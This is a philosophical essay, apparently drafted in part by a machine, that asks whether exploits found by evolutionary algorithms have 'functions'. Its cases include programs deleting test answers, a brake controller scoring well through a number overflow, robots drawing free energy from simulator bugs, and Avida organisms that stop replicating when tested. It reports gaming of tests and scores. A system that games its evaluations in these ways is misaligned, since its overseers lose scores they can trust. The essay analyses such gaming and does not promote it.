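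The published account does not make clear which of these cases is closest to what happened. "Many" perfect scores suggests that some programs had received their scores before the files disappeared, while "all of its peers" suggests that none had. GenProg experiments also often ran tests in parallel, so there may have been no clear order. Whether deletion had a function in that run depends on when the files were deleted relative to scoring, which nobody had reason to record.

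Millikan's definition and Garson's can also disagree about such a case. Suppose that the experimenter erases any population in which no program passes the tests, and that one program saves its population by deleting the answers before any scoring. Its offspring delete files as it did, and they exist because it deleted the answers, which seems to satisfy Millikan's definition. On Garson's theory deletion has no function, because the deleter did not out-reproduce or outlast anything in its population (unless separate runs count as rivals within a larger population). Garson's verdict fits better with the idea that a function explains why a trait is there. Deletion explains why any programs remain, but not why they include deleters, since it preserved the other programs equally well.

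### When a function explains very little

The deleter's brief advantage also raises a broader problem for the selected-effects theory, whose main appeal is that a trait's function explains why the trait is there. Christie, Brusse and colleagues (2021) argue in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that a trait can have a selected-effect function that does little to explain its presence. Paul Griffiths, a co-author, had proposed a selected-effects definition in 1993.

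Christie and colleagues combine the published definitions into one. A trait has an effect as its function if four things are true:

- Some ancestral populations varied in the trait.
- The trait made the effect more likely.
- The effect gave some ancestors more offspring than they would have had with an alternative that existed at the time.
- This advantage influenced how common the trait is now.

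The definition covers only occasions when the trait did better than its rivals. That is enough if conditions stay the same, as when stripes protect zebras from flies whose preferences never change. But suppose flies evolve to prefer whatever pattern is most common among the animals they bite. Stripes then protect zebras only while they are rare, and would attract flies if most animals had them. Under the definition, the function of stripes is still to reduce bites, with no mention of this condition.

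Their main real-world example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches are aggressive and drive black-headed ones away from nest holes. As red heads become common, they spend more effort fighting each other and less on their young, and the black heads raise more chicks. Wild populations settle at about three black heads to one red. Under the definition, the red heads' high hormone levels have the function of defeating rivals for nest holes. That function does not explain why only a quarter of the birds have the trait.

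In the hawk-dove game, the textbook model behind this example, the contested resource is worth V and losing a fight does harm C. If C is greater than V, the share of aggressive animals settles at V/C, so it is a quarter when the harm is four times the value of the resource. The share depends on the harm as much as on the value of the resource, but the function includes only the resource.

Conditions can also vary without any such feedback. In another example, one type of organism has a reproductive output of 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad years, an average of 0.75, while a steadier type has 0.71 every year. Despite its lower average, the steadier type does better in the long run because growth multiplies from year to year. After one good and one bad year, it has multiplied by about 0.504 and the other type by 0.5. This advantage depends on both kinds of year, so describing the function only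 in terms of bad years leaves out half the explanation.

Defenders of the theory might say that a function explains only why a trait exists, not how common it is. Christie and colleagues answer that red-headed populations can collapse without black heads, so whether red heads exist also depends on the balance between the two.

Defenders might also claim only that a function is relevant to why a trait exists. Christie and colleagues reply that this would count too many effects as functions, including the heart's thumping noise, since doctors have saved many lives by listening to it. This example is weaker than it looks, because a defender who claims only relevance can still require that ancestors varied in the trait, and nobody has shown that people with audible hearts outbred people with silent ones.

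Another option is to apply the theory only where conditions are steady. This would be a serious limitation, because Millikan and Neander wanted above all to explain signals and mental representations. Signals evolve through feedback, since sending a signal is beneficial only if others respond to it, and responding is beneficial only if others send it.

Christie and colleagues accept that, even with feedback, a function can explain a trait that becomes less advantageous as it spreads, as long as it keeps its advantage until it has displaced its rivals.

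Their argument does not work against the program that returns an empty list. As long as the tests stay the same, that program gets full marks no matter how many others do the same, and it never does worse than a program that sorts badly. Its function explains its spread as well as pumping explains the spread of hearts. Deleting the files, when they are restored each time, is close to the case they accept. The advantage of deleting them shrinks as more programs do it, but it never becomes a disadvantage.

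They have a much stronger point about deletion when the files stay missing. All four parts of their definition hold for the deleter that GenProg scores fourth, but after that generation only chance affects its share. By a standard result in population genetics, the probability that such a trait takes over the whole population equals its current share, ignoring mutation. Deletion's one good generation therefore raises that probability from 10 per cent to about 11.8 per cent. If deletion does take over, the definition implies that it is common because it gave an ancestor extra copies, when the main reason is luck.

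A defender can fix this by counting only recent selection, as Godfrey-Smith does, so that deletion loses its function once it stops making a difference. Christie and colleagues say that their objection applies whichever period of evolution counts. That is true of the finches, where selection continues and the balance between the two types is still most of the explanation, but not of the deleter, whose function explains little only because the definition counts an advantage that ended long ago.

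The finches are therefore the harder case and give defenders a good reason to stop claiming that a function explains how common a trait is. They can still use function to identify the effect that selection acted on, which is enough to distinguish the heart's pumping from its thumping. To explain how common a trait is, they also need to know how its advantage changed as it spread.

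## An aircraft brake that scored well by overflowing a number

In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program that would control a cable brake to stop landing aircraft safely. The programs that scored best called for a force so large that it overflowed a number in the simulation, and it would have been disastrous for a real aircraft. The trick raised only their own scores, so, unlike deleting the test answers, it clearly gave them an advantage over their rivals. Its proper function is still hard to settle, because Feldt wanted programs that stopped aircraft safely, while his algorithm copied programs that scored well.

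### A force too large to store

Lehman and colleagues set the story on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998) describes the same kind of system on a runway. An incoming aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and a computer sets the pressure on the drums as the aircraft slows. The system has to handle aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, and it should stop them smoothly without exceeding what the brakes, the aircraft's structure or the pilot can withstand.

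Braking harder stops an aircraft sooner but strains it more. A 20-tonne aircraft landing at 80 metres per second needs a steady force of about 200,000 newtons, roughly its own weight, to stop in 320 metres, and ten times that to stop in 32 metres. A good fitness function therefore has to penalise force, and that penalty made the exploit possible.

Feldt used genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary algorithm in which the candidates are computer programs. The experimenter supplies building blocks, such as variables, constants and functions, and the system assembles the first programs from them. Later programs combine parts of their parents.

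Feldt thought the problem was hard and expected it to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately. They seemed to work even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. It was miscalculating the force when the aircraft's hook attaches to the cable.

A computer that sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a number can store only numbers up to some limit. Past the limit the number may roll over to zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. Suppose the limit is 65,535, as it is for a whole number that occupies sixteen binary digits. A force of 60,000 units then counts as 60,000 and earns a terrible score, but a force of 65,536 counts as 0. Zero force means no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the controller gets a perfect score. (Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point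 overflow. On most computers a floating-point number that grows too large becomes "infinity", not zero, so the simulator probably handled the force as a whole number at some stage.)

These controllers appeared to brake very efficiently, which is puzzling because an aircraft does not stop if no force acts on it. Perhaps the false zero affected only the calculation of strain, or only some moments of the landing. If so, the controllers did stop the simulated aircraft, and selection may have favoured them partly for that, but it cannot have favoured them for stopping it safely.

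Feldt had another reason to care about faults in a simulator. In his 1998 work, he wanted many different controllers so that several could run side by side and outvote any one that failed. He evolved 80 of them and ran each on 10,000 test cases. *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) reports on 435 controllers. Feldt warned that the environment that scores the programs must be free of errors, because all of them depend on it. If every controller was selected because of the same overflow, voting among them would not protect against that fault.

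### How much selection was there?

The overflowing controllers appeared so early that selection may have had little to do with them. If they were already in the first population, they arose by chance, and their overflow had no function yet, for the same reason that the first tall creature's height had none.

This could easily have happened. With a limit of 65,535, the product of 256 and 256 rolls over to zero, as does any other product with at least sixteen factors of two. A random assembly of multiplications and large constants might well produce one. Combining two parents can also create a new overflow entirely from inherited parts. If each parent multiplies a small number by 256, neither exceeds the limit, but a child that inherits both multiplications always gets zero.

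A little selection is enough to change the verdict on whether the overflow has a proper function. Suppose that 20 programs in a population of 1,000 overflow at the start, and that each leaves twice as many copies as a program that does not. After six generations, more than half the population overflows. Selection explains how the exploit went from rare to common, and none of the definitions of function requires more than that. It doesn't matter that selection did not produce the exploit or refine it in many small steps, as it refined the eye.

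Feldt's own purpose, by contrast, did not have to wait for any copying. It was there from the start.

### The designer's purpose

Most people assume that an artifact is for whatever its maker intended. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls this view intentionalism and argues against it. She quotes Valerie Hardcastle, who says in its favor that we can find out what a microwave oven is for by talking to the engineers. Under intentionalism, Feldt's controllers are for stopping aircraft safely, and the ones that overflow are defective.

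Inventions provide the best evidence for intentionalism. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, cites the first twist corkscrew, which the Reverend Samuel Henshall invented in 1795. It was for opening wine bottles before it had opened any, so past success cannot account for its function. Henshall only expected his corkscrew to work, and Garson insists that an expected advantage is not a kind of real advantage.

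Garson argues against Edmond Goblot, a French philosopher who tried to bring organisms and artifacts under one theory around 1900. Goblot thought that natural selection and design both pick one possibility over others because of an apparent advantage, except that a designer judges the possibilities before trying them. Garson replies that only natural selection depends on advantages that have actually occurred. He defends the selected-effects theory for organisms but thinks artifacts get their functions from some relation to people's mental states, and he recommends giving up the search for one theory of both.

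An evolved controller is hard to place in this division because it has a record of success before anybody uses it. But that record is of scoring well, and Feldt could only hope that a high-scoring program would also brake well. The overflowing controllers had a real advantage in the simulator, but any advantage on the runway was imagined.

Intentionalism also fits how people would treat such a controller. If an airfield installed one and it wrecked an aircraft, investigators would call it defective, even if they knew it had done exactly what made its ancestors successful.

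However, Feldt never had these programs in mind the way Henshall had his corkscrew in mind. He had a description of what he wanted, and the algorithm returned something that did not fit it. If a customer orders a brake and the supplier sends a paperweight, the paperweight is the wrong item, not a defective brake. An intentionalist needs a reason to treat the controller differently. One fairly good reason is that the controller sets the pressure on the drums, so it does a brake controller's job, though badly. Such a reason is harder to find for Krcah's motionless towers, which hardly resemble jumpers.

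Eaton also objects more generally that it would take something like magic for a maker's goals to get into an inanimate object. This seems hasty, since a ring can be a wedding present because of what somebody intended, without anything magical happening to the metal. An intentionalist can say the same of functions, as Garson does when he ties them to a relation with mental states.

Her examples of makers who were wrong about their own products are more persuasive. Edison thought of the phonograph mainly as a tool for tasks such as dictation, and for some time he resisted its use for music. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant. In such cases a thing's function comes from the later use that led people to keep reproducing it, whatever its maker had planned.

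Lehman and colleagues report that the overflow led to ideas about using evolution to find bugs in software. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) later proposed evolving programs early in a project to learn which inputs are difficult and what effect different requirements have. This work suggests a sharper test, in which two engineers run the same evolutionary algorithm with the same random numbers, one to get a brake and the other to expose faults in the simulator. They get identical controllers with identical histories of selection, but on the intentionalist view the first engineer's controller is defective and the second's is excellent.

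An intentionalist can accept this, since one of two identical stones can be a paperweight and the other a doorstop. But Feldt's intention answers only the first of two questions that Eaton borrows from the art historian Michael Baxandall, who asks of an artifact "Why at all and why thus?" It explains why there was a run, and so why there are any controllers. To explain why they overflow, we need to know what the algorithm rewarded.

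### Artificial selection as a bridge

Eaton thinks that selection gives artifacts their functions too. She argues from domestic animals, which are both organisms and products of human purposes. The Basset Hound has long, hanging ears that let in little air and tend to get infected. People originally bred these dogs to track small game, and the ears helped trap scent near the nose. Few American owners hunt with them now, but breeders still choose dogs with long ears because the ears look appealing. The function of the ears has therefore changed from trapping scent to looking cute, with no change in their shape.

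The selected-effects theory applies to this case as easily as to hearts. A breeder chooses which dogs reproduce, whereas in nature some animals fail to reproduce, but Eaton regards this as a difference of degree. She argues that tools develop in much the same way. Early forks had two widely spaced prongs for carving and serving. People made variants with more tines, kept the ones that were better at carrying food to the mouth, and copied those. Even a fork that someone uses only to scrape pans is for eating with, because that is why people kept making forks.

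Eaton admits that the parallel is imperfect, since forks do not reproduce themselves and have no genes. Evolved programs ought to fit her argument better than forks do, because a machine copies them, with variation, according to how they perform. If a dog's ears can have a function because breeders selected them for it, the overflow should be able to have one because Feldt's algorithm selected controllers that produced it, and a controller that overflows would then be performing its function.

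This argument has a gap, however. On Eaton's account, a tool succeeds when some members of society value what it does, whether or not its maker intended it. Breeders value cute ears, but nobody valued the overflow when the algorithm was copying it.

Suppose a breeder wants heavy dogs but weighs them on faulty scales, which give a higher reading if the dog leans against the wall. After many generations, all the dogs lean. Leaning got their ancestors chosen, but the breeder never valued it and may not have noticed it. If only valued effects count as functions, leaning has no function, and neither does the overflow. If none of the overflowing controllers' ancestors stopped aircraft safely, the controllers don't have that function either, so they would have no function at all.

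Someone who wants the overflow to have a function should therefore drop the requirement that anybody valued it, and say that it is enough for an effect to have caused the copying. Garson's point that functions do not depend on anyone's present values partly supports this, since what a past selector did is a historical fact. But dropping the requirement weakens the comparison with forks, which is persuasive largely because people wanted what forks do. Artificial selection shows that a person's choices can create functions, but Feldt's case leaves open whether a person's mistakes can too.

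### Two functions that conflict

Like the cleaning robot that blocked its sensor, the controller can have two functions on Millikan's theory. It can have a direct function of making the force roll over to zero, and perhaps also a derived function, which comes from Feldt, of stopping aircraft safely.

Roloff states more exactly when something has a derived function. Its producer must have two functions and perform one by performing the other. The producer must also have made that thing in roughly the way such producers worked when they were successful. A bee's brain, for example, sends other bees to nectar by producing a dance. A dance that points south-east then has the function of sending bees south-east, even if no bee has ever danced it before.

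Feldt's system was supposed to stop aircraft safely by producing a controller. The doubtful condition is that it must have produced the overflowing controllers in roughly the right way. When such a system succeeds, programs score well because they do the job, but these controllers' scores had nothing to do with safety. Roloff argues that the condition has to be applied generously. A false belief does not arise in quite the way true beliefs do, but it still has the function of a belief, since otherwise it could not count as a failure. By this standard, the overflowing controllers probably meet the condition, because a working algorithm produced them from false information about the force.

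Derived functions also make the number of generations less important. Overflowing would not be a direct function of a controller that Feldt took from the first population, but the controller could already have the derived function of stopping aircraft. One of its copies could have both functions. When that copy called for an enormous force, it would perform its direct function but fail to perform its derived one.

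The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg thinks that this kind of conflict discredits Garson's generalized theory, and she uses drug addiction as her example. According to Garson, addictive drugs may strengthen the brain connections that led a person to take them, and the strengthened connections then acquire the function of causing drug use. He infers that addiction may not be a dysfunction. Fagerberg replies that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, probably evolved to hold back harmful impulses, and that addiction works partly by interfering with this. Garson's theory therefore implies that the same effect of the same brain region is both a function and a dysfunction.

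Fagerberg accepts that a trait can have two functions. A male fiddler crab's big claw is both a sexual signal and a weapon, and a large claw with a weak grip works as a signal but fails as a weapon. But these are two different effects, whereas in addiction there is only one. She compares addiction to foot-binding in nineteenth-century China. Bound feet looked dainty, as custom required, and so were no good for walking. This is not puzzling, because custom and evolution set different kinds of standard. Fagerberg thinks Garson has merged two kinds of standard in the same way, so his theory gives confusing answers about disease. This also undermines his main argument, that restricting functions to those that come from evolution is arbitrary, because avoiding such conflicts would be a good reason for the restriction.

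Garson accepts that functions can conflict and regards this as an interesting result. He points out that a theory of belief is not refuted if it allows a person to hold contradictory beliefs. He adds that the traditional theory has conflicts too, because selection can act at several levels. In insects called water striders, for example, selection between individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection between groups works against it.

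The water striders do not quite match Fagerberg's case. Selection between groups makes aggression less common, but it does not give aggression a second function that it fails to perform. Millikan's sarcastic phrase is a better match because it has two contrary functions. It also suggests that Fagerberg's objection, if it succeeds, applies to Millikan as well as to Garson.

The objection is strongest in medicine, where doctors want "dysfunction" to help them decide whether something is a disorder. An answer of both yes and no doesn't help them decide. A double answer is less of a problem for Feldt's controller. Anyone who separates the standard set by intention from the standard set by selection, as Fagerberg would, also has to say that the controller meets one and violates the other. She would disagree with Millikan only about whether both standards belong to one kind of function. Airfield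 operators can ignore that question, since they care only whether the controller stops aircraft safely. A philosopher who wants to know what the controller is really for probably has to accept that there is no single answer.

### Three senses of "unwanted"

The overflow was unwanted, but an effect can be unwanted because it goes against the designer's aim, is bad for whatever has it, or is contrary to a function. These often occur together, so it is easy to infer one from another without noticing.

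Biologists have long known of genes that spread while harming their carriers. An animal with two versions of a gene normally passes each version to about half of its offspring. A segregation distorter is a gene that is passed to more than half. In house mice, a male with one copy of a distorter called the t haplotype can pass it to around nine in ten of his offspring, because the t haplotype disables sperm that carry the other version. Mice that inherit two copies often die before birth, and the males that survive are sterile.

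A distorter gene can spread even though it harms its carriers. Suppose ordinary animals leave two surviving offspring each, and an ordinary version of the gene gets into one of them on average. Animals of either sex with one copy of the distorter leave only 1.6 offspring, but pass it to 90 per cent of them. That makes 1.44 copies, so the distorter increases by 44 per cent per generation while it is rare. As it becomes common, more animals inherit two copies, and the extra harm may stop it from spreading further.

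Selection favours the distorter because it disables rival sperm, so on Millikan's definition disabling rival sperm is its function, even if it harms the mouse. Philosophers who require functions to benefit the organism would disagree. But anyone who accepts that the distorter has this function cannot argue that the overflow has none simply because it is harmful.

The comparison ends there, because the distorter harms its own carrier, while the overflow would have harmed the pilot and not the program. A program has no health to lose. In the sense that matters to selection, only a change in how many copies it leaves can be good or bad for it, and the overflow increased that number.

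A trait that harms a dog's health can still help it have more offspring. A Basset Hound's long ears get infected, but they also get the dog chosen for breeding. A puppy born with short ears would be healthier but less likely to have puppies of its own. In the table, "bad for the bearer" means bad for health or survival in animals, and bad for the number of copies in programs.

| Trait or condition | Against a designer's or breeder's aim? | Bad for the bearer? | Contrary to a function? |
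|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow in Feldt's controllers | yes | no | not to the direct one, but to the derived one if there is one |
| Segregation distorter in a mouse | no designer | yes | not to the gene's own |
| Long ears on a Basset Hound | no | yes | no |
| Short ears on a Basset puppy | yes | no | yes |
| Cardiac arrest | no designer | yes | yes |

People who call the overflow a malfunction usually mean that it is not what Feldt wanted. That is true, but it only places the overflow in the first column. The overflow belongs in the last column only if Feldt's aim gives the controller a function. Millikan's account of derived functions allows this, while Eaton rejects it because she holds that a maker's intention can never confer a function by itself.

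## Robots and circuits that worked only under the conditions they evolved in

Feldt's controllers scored well only because his simulator could not store large numbers. If someone fixed the simulator, the programs would still call for the same enormous force but get a terrible score, even though neither they nor their history had changed. Whether they would then have a function they could not perform, or no function at all, depends on how the selected-effects theory treats the conditions in which selection took place.

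### Free energy in a simulator

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots with bodies made of many small cells. Their simulator, like most, calculated motion one time step at a time. Short steps are accurate but slow to compute, so the simulator set the step length by the size of the body, using shorter steps for robots with more cells.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots evolved to have only a few cells. During a long time step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator next checked for a collision. The simulator then detected the cells underground and pushed them back up. Nothing had resisted the cells on the way down, so the upward push gave the robots extra energy, which made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

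The length of the step greatly affects how much energy a cell can gain, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a cell falls at one metre per second and the ground pushes back like a spring. With a step of a thousandth of a second, the cell gets at most a millimetre below the surface before the simulator reacts, but with a step of a hundredth of a second it can get a centimetre below. The energy in a spring grows with the square of its compression, so the deeper cell can gain a hundred times as much energy.

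The patch increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and changed the calculation of the time step.

Sims's swimmers gained energy from a different error. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which in its simplest form assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. The error is small when things move slowly, but a body part that swings back and forth quickly overshoots at every step and ends up with too much energy. If a part moves like a weight on a spring and takes 628 steps to complete a swing, the method adds about 6.5 per cent to its energy per swing. If it swings ten times as fast, the method adds about 87 per cent. Some of the creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. A bug in the collision code threw Sims's jumpers into the air when they knocked the corners of two body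 parts together in a certain way.

### A tone detector and an accidental radio

Real hardware has peculiarities of its own. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes evolving a circuit to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Thompson used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire, and 1,800 bits specified the wiring of a ten-by-ten corner of cells. The algorithm loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it ten bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The chip had no clock to time the tones against, and one cycle of the lower tone lasts about 200,000 times as long as a cell takes to react.

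After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady five volts for one tone and zero for the other. Only 32 of the hundred cells mattered. Some of these had no connection to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

This circuit did what Thompson wanted, so it is not an exploit. It is still a useful comparison because it also relied on conditions that nobody had chosen.

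Thompson's own results are less dramatic than the account by Lehman and colleagues, who write that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and exploited peculiarities of that particular chip. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which the population had evolved. It began to make errors when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows. He did not try a second chip, but he moved the final population to another part of the same one. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its score, while another was within 0.1 per cent of perfect. After a hundred more generations, the population had a perfect circuit again.

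In *The Evolved Radio*, Bird and Layzell describe Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors. Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so to get evolution started he also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators, but some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the two milliseconds in which the algorithm took its samples. Tracks on the printed circuit board acted as the aerial.

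Other circuits in the same laboratory depended on the equipment around them. Some worked only while Layzell had his oscilloscope attached, because current leaked to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

### Normal conditions

To tell whether an evolved circuit or robot that stops working is broken, we need to know which conditions it is supposed to work in. A radio, for example, is not broken just because the station has stopped broadcasting.

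Millikan thinks that philosophers often say "normal conditions" without explaining what they mean. Her desk lamp lights up when she presses the switch, but not if it is unplugged or under water. Normal conditions cannot just be those in which a thing works properly, because "properly" is part of what we are trying to explain. They are not average conditions either. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, but a vacuum would not be normal for mice. They are also not ideal conditions, which for a mouse would include a world without cats.

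She defines a trait's Normal conditions (capitalized to mark her technical sense) historically, as those in which it succeeded in the past and was copied as a result. These conditions need not be common. A mating display may usually fail to attract a mate, but its Normal conditions are still those in which it worked.

Normal conditions for the vibrating robots include a simulator that gives small bodies long time steps. Those for the accidental radios include a nearby computer that emits suitable signals, and those for Thompson's circuit include temperatures within the range in which it evolved. Thompson makes nearly the same point about the circuit's performance in that range, writing that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

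This lets us distinguish a damaged trait from a sound trait in the wrong surroundings. Suppose a mutation gives one robot a much larger body. The old simulator now gives it short steps, so it barely moves. A second robot has the same body as its successful parents, but it also barely moves because someone runs it in the patched simulator. On Millikan's view, both have the function of moving by vibration and neither can perform it. But only the first has something wrong with it, since the second would work again in the old simulator.

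The first robot is like a heart in cardiac arrest, and the second is like healthy lungs under water. The cleaning robot whose sensor has moved to the ceiling is also like the lungs. It fails to do what selection favoured, but calling this a malfunction wrongly suggests that the robot itself is in bad condition.

It can be hard to tell which conditions are Normal, because not everything present when a trait succeeded helped it succeed. The soldering iron was not a Normal condition for the oscillators, even if it was plugged in throughout the run. They stopped when somebody unplugged it, but when Layzell reloaded the same circuit, it worked with the iron on or off, as long as he set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell think the circuit depended on some initial state, such as an electrical charge, which the order of the switches produced and a disturbance could destroy. The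 oscilloscope used to measure the circuits, however, was necessary for those that leaked current through it.

It can also be unclear where the trait ends and its surroundings begin. When Thompson moved his best circuit, its 1,800 bits stayed the same but the silicon changed. If the trait is the list of bits, it is a sound trait in slightly wrong surroundings. If the trait is the working circuit, which includes the silicon, the move produced a slightly defective one. I see no conflict between these descriptions, since a good seed can grow into a stunted plant in poor soil.

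Experimenters can change what counts as Normal by changing the tests. Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that passed all those tests would have a much wider range of Normal conditions, and fewer of its failures could be attributed to its surroundings.

Garson (2018), in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, argues that the propensity theory depends on history, even though it is meant to consider only what a trait tends to do now. On this theory, a trait's function is roughly an effect that tends to help its bearer survive in its natural habitat. His reason is that the idea of a natural habitat already refers to the past. The vibrating robots illustrate his point. Vibration helps a robot in the old simulator but not in the patched one, and nothing about the robot's present condition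 makes either simulator its natural habitat.

### How long a function lasts after a patch

Millikan's definition has no time limit. Suppose the vibrating robots keep evolving for ten thousand generations after the patch, and a few still have the tiny bodies that once made them vibrate. If those bodies exist because vibrating got their ancestors copied, the bodies still have the function of vibrating.

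Godfrey-Smith's modern-history view gives a different answer because it counts only recent selection. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, explains the reasons for this restriction. One is that feathers may have spread at first because they kept animals warm, and only later because they helped them fly. Another is the existence of vestigial traits, like the emu's wings. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe the human appendix as an adaptation that is no longer adaptive. A defender of the modern-history view can describe the tiny bodies in the same way, acknowledging their history without giving them a function.

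On the day of the patch, both views imply that the robots have a function they cannot perform, because selection for vibration was still going on in the previous generation, which is recent by any standard. The views differ only once that selection is no longer recent. Godfrey-Smith does not say when that is, but Schwartz quotes a definition from Griffiths, on which the relevant period is long enough that a useless trait would be expected to show significant decay, given the mutation rate and population size.

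Thompson's settings can be used to estimate this period. His algorithm changed an average of 2.7 of the 1,800 bits in each copy, so each bit had a 0.15 per cent chance of changing. Suppose an exploit depends on 20 particular bits, and changing any one of them ruins it. The chance that a copy keeps all 20 is 0.9985²⁰, or about 97 per cent. If a patch then makes the exploit irrelevant to the score, the share of the population that still has it shrinks on average by about 3 per cent per generation. (This ignores the mixing of parents, mutations that repair the exploit, and the one unchanged copy that Thompson kept of each generation's best circuit.)

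| Bits the exploit depends on | Generations until half the population has lost it | Generations until nine-tenths have lost it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 231 | 767 |
| 20 | 23 | 77 |
| 200 | 2 | 8 |

If significant decay means that half to nine-tenths of the population has lost the exploit, a 20-bit exploit loses its function between 23 and 77 generations after the patch. Thompson's generations took about four minutes each, so this would happen the same day. Halving the mutation rate would roughly double the time. A setting in the algorithm can therefore prolong a function, which may seem odd, but a fixed cutoff in years or generations would be more arbitrary because it would ignore how quickly useless traits disappear.

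In practice, the robots might not last that long. If one robot in 50 can crawl, and crawlers leave twice as many copies as the rest, crawlers will be the majority after six generations, like the overflowing controllers in the earlier example. The exploit would then mostly disappear before its function lapsed.

A robot saved on a disk is different, because no generations pass while it is stored. If somebody runs it in the patched simulator twenty years later, it still has its function by Griffiths's measure of time, so the modern-history view agrees with Millikan. This seems right, since the robot hasn't changed and it can't move because of the patch, not because of the years in storage.

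Moving Thompson's circuit to new silicon also differs from patching the simulator, because the algorithm kept rewarding circuits for telling the tones apart. Their function therefore continued while they adapted. A patch that removes free energy ends the selection for vibration.

Schwartz has a serious objection to the modern-history view. A useful trait can persist without recent selection for what makes it useful, either because no variants arise or because the variants die for other reasons. For example, birds whose feathers are worse for flying might also be worse at keeping warm, and die before they try to fly. Biologists rarely have the data to rule out these possibilities, so on the modern-history view they could rarely be sure that even a heart has the function of pumping.

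Ignorance is less of a problem with evolved programs, because an experimenter can make a variant and score it. But the objection also works when we know all the facts. Suppose that every robot vibrates equally well, and the experimenter switches off mutation but leaves the bug in place. Without variation, there is no more selection. Godfrey-Smith's view implies that vibration eventually loses its function, even though the robots move as they did before and would score badly if they stopped vibrating.

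Griffiths avoids this result by also counting selection that would have occurred if mutation had continued at its expected rate. Schwartz avoids it with his "continuing usefulness" account, which requires that selection favoured the trait for the effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and that the effect contributed to survival and reproduction recently. On both views, the function can lapse some time after a patch, but not merely because mutation has stopped. They handle this case better than Godfrey-Smith's version because a patch removes the benefit of vibrating, while switching off mutation only removes the rivals needed to reveal that benefit.

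### Can a bug be part of an environment?

All of this assumes that a bug can be one of a trait's Normal conditions. Someone might object that the robots' environment was the ground, gravity and whatever else the simulator was supposed to represent. The bug was a failure to represent that environment, so it cannot have been part of it. On this view, the robots never succeeded in their environment, and their vibration never had a function.

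This objection wrongly defines the environment by what the programmer intended, since a bug is code that differs from what somebody wanted. The robots' scores depended on what the code did. If Cheney's team had made the ground springy on purpose, as a feature of an alien planet, the same robots would have received the same scores and left the same copies.

An environment can include things nobody intended, as the environments of wild animals do. The accidental radio is an example from outside a simulator. Layzell did not intend radio signals to be part of his experiment, but they were plainly part of the laboratory environment. Similarly, the designers of Thompson's chip meant groups of transistors to behave as digital switches, but the evolved circuit used whatever electrical behaviour the transistors actually had.

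A better version of the objection is that the long time step did not exist independently of the robots, since each robot's body determined it. But animals also affect the conditions they live in. A beaver's dam creates the pond where its tail helps it swim, and the pond is still part of the beaver's environment. Bird and Layzell cite the biologist Richard Lewontin for the related idea that we can identify an ecological niche only by reference to the organism that occupies it.

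Bird and Layzell see an important difference between simulations and the physical world, arguing that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a truly new kind of sensor. The programmer has to specify in advance how the environment can affect the device, so a simulated transistor cannot pick up radio waves unless somebody has programmed them. The vibrating robots do not refute this, since everything they did followed from rules already in the code, but they do show that a programmer can specify a rule without foreseeing its effects. A bug in the code can be as much a part of the environment as the ground if selection inside a simulator is real selection, which is a further question.

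## Digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

In every case so far, the experimenter's program scored the candidates, picked the winners and copied them, so some readers may doubt that this is real selection. There is less reason to doubt it in systems such as Avida, where the programs copy themselves and compete for room. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who helped to write Avida, once tried to stop its organisms from evolving to replicate faster. They got faster anyway, and when he tested them, they stopped replicating.

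### Programs that copy themselves

Avida runs a population of small programs known as digital organisms. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues describe the version they used in 2003. Each organism has a simulated processor that runs its genome, a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The first organism had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the genome one instruction at a time and 35 did nothing.

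When an organism copied itself, each instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing, and the new genome had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. About one copy in five therefore contained at least one mutation.

The organisms live on a grid with room for 3,600. A new organism takes over its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, and any organism already there dies. Organisms that copy themselves quickly therefore fill the grid by replacing their neighbours.

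Avida also supplies 32-digit binary numbers. An organism runs faster if it outputs the correct result of certain logical operations on these numbers. The two easiest operations double its speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplies it by 32. The rewards multiply together, but each operation counts only once in a lifetime.

No rule in Avida picks which organisms to copy, but the experimenters have some influence because they set the rewards. A reward helps an organism only if the organism spends the extra processing time copying itself. An organism with a mutation that earned the EQU reward but broke its copying code would leave no offspring.

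### The test and two ways past it

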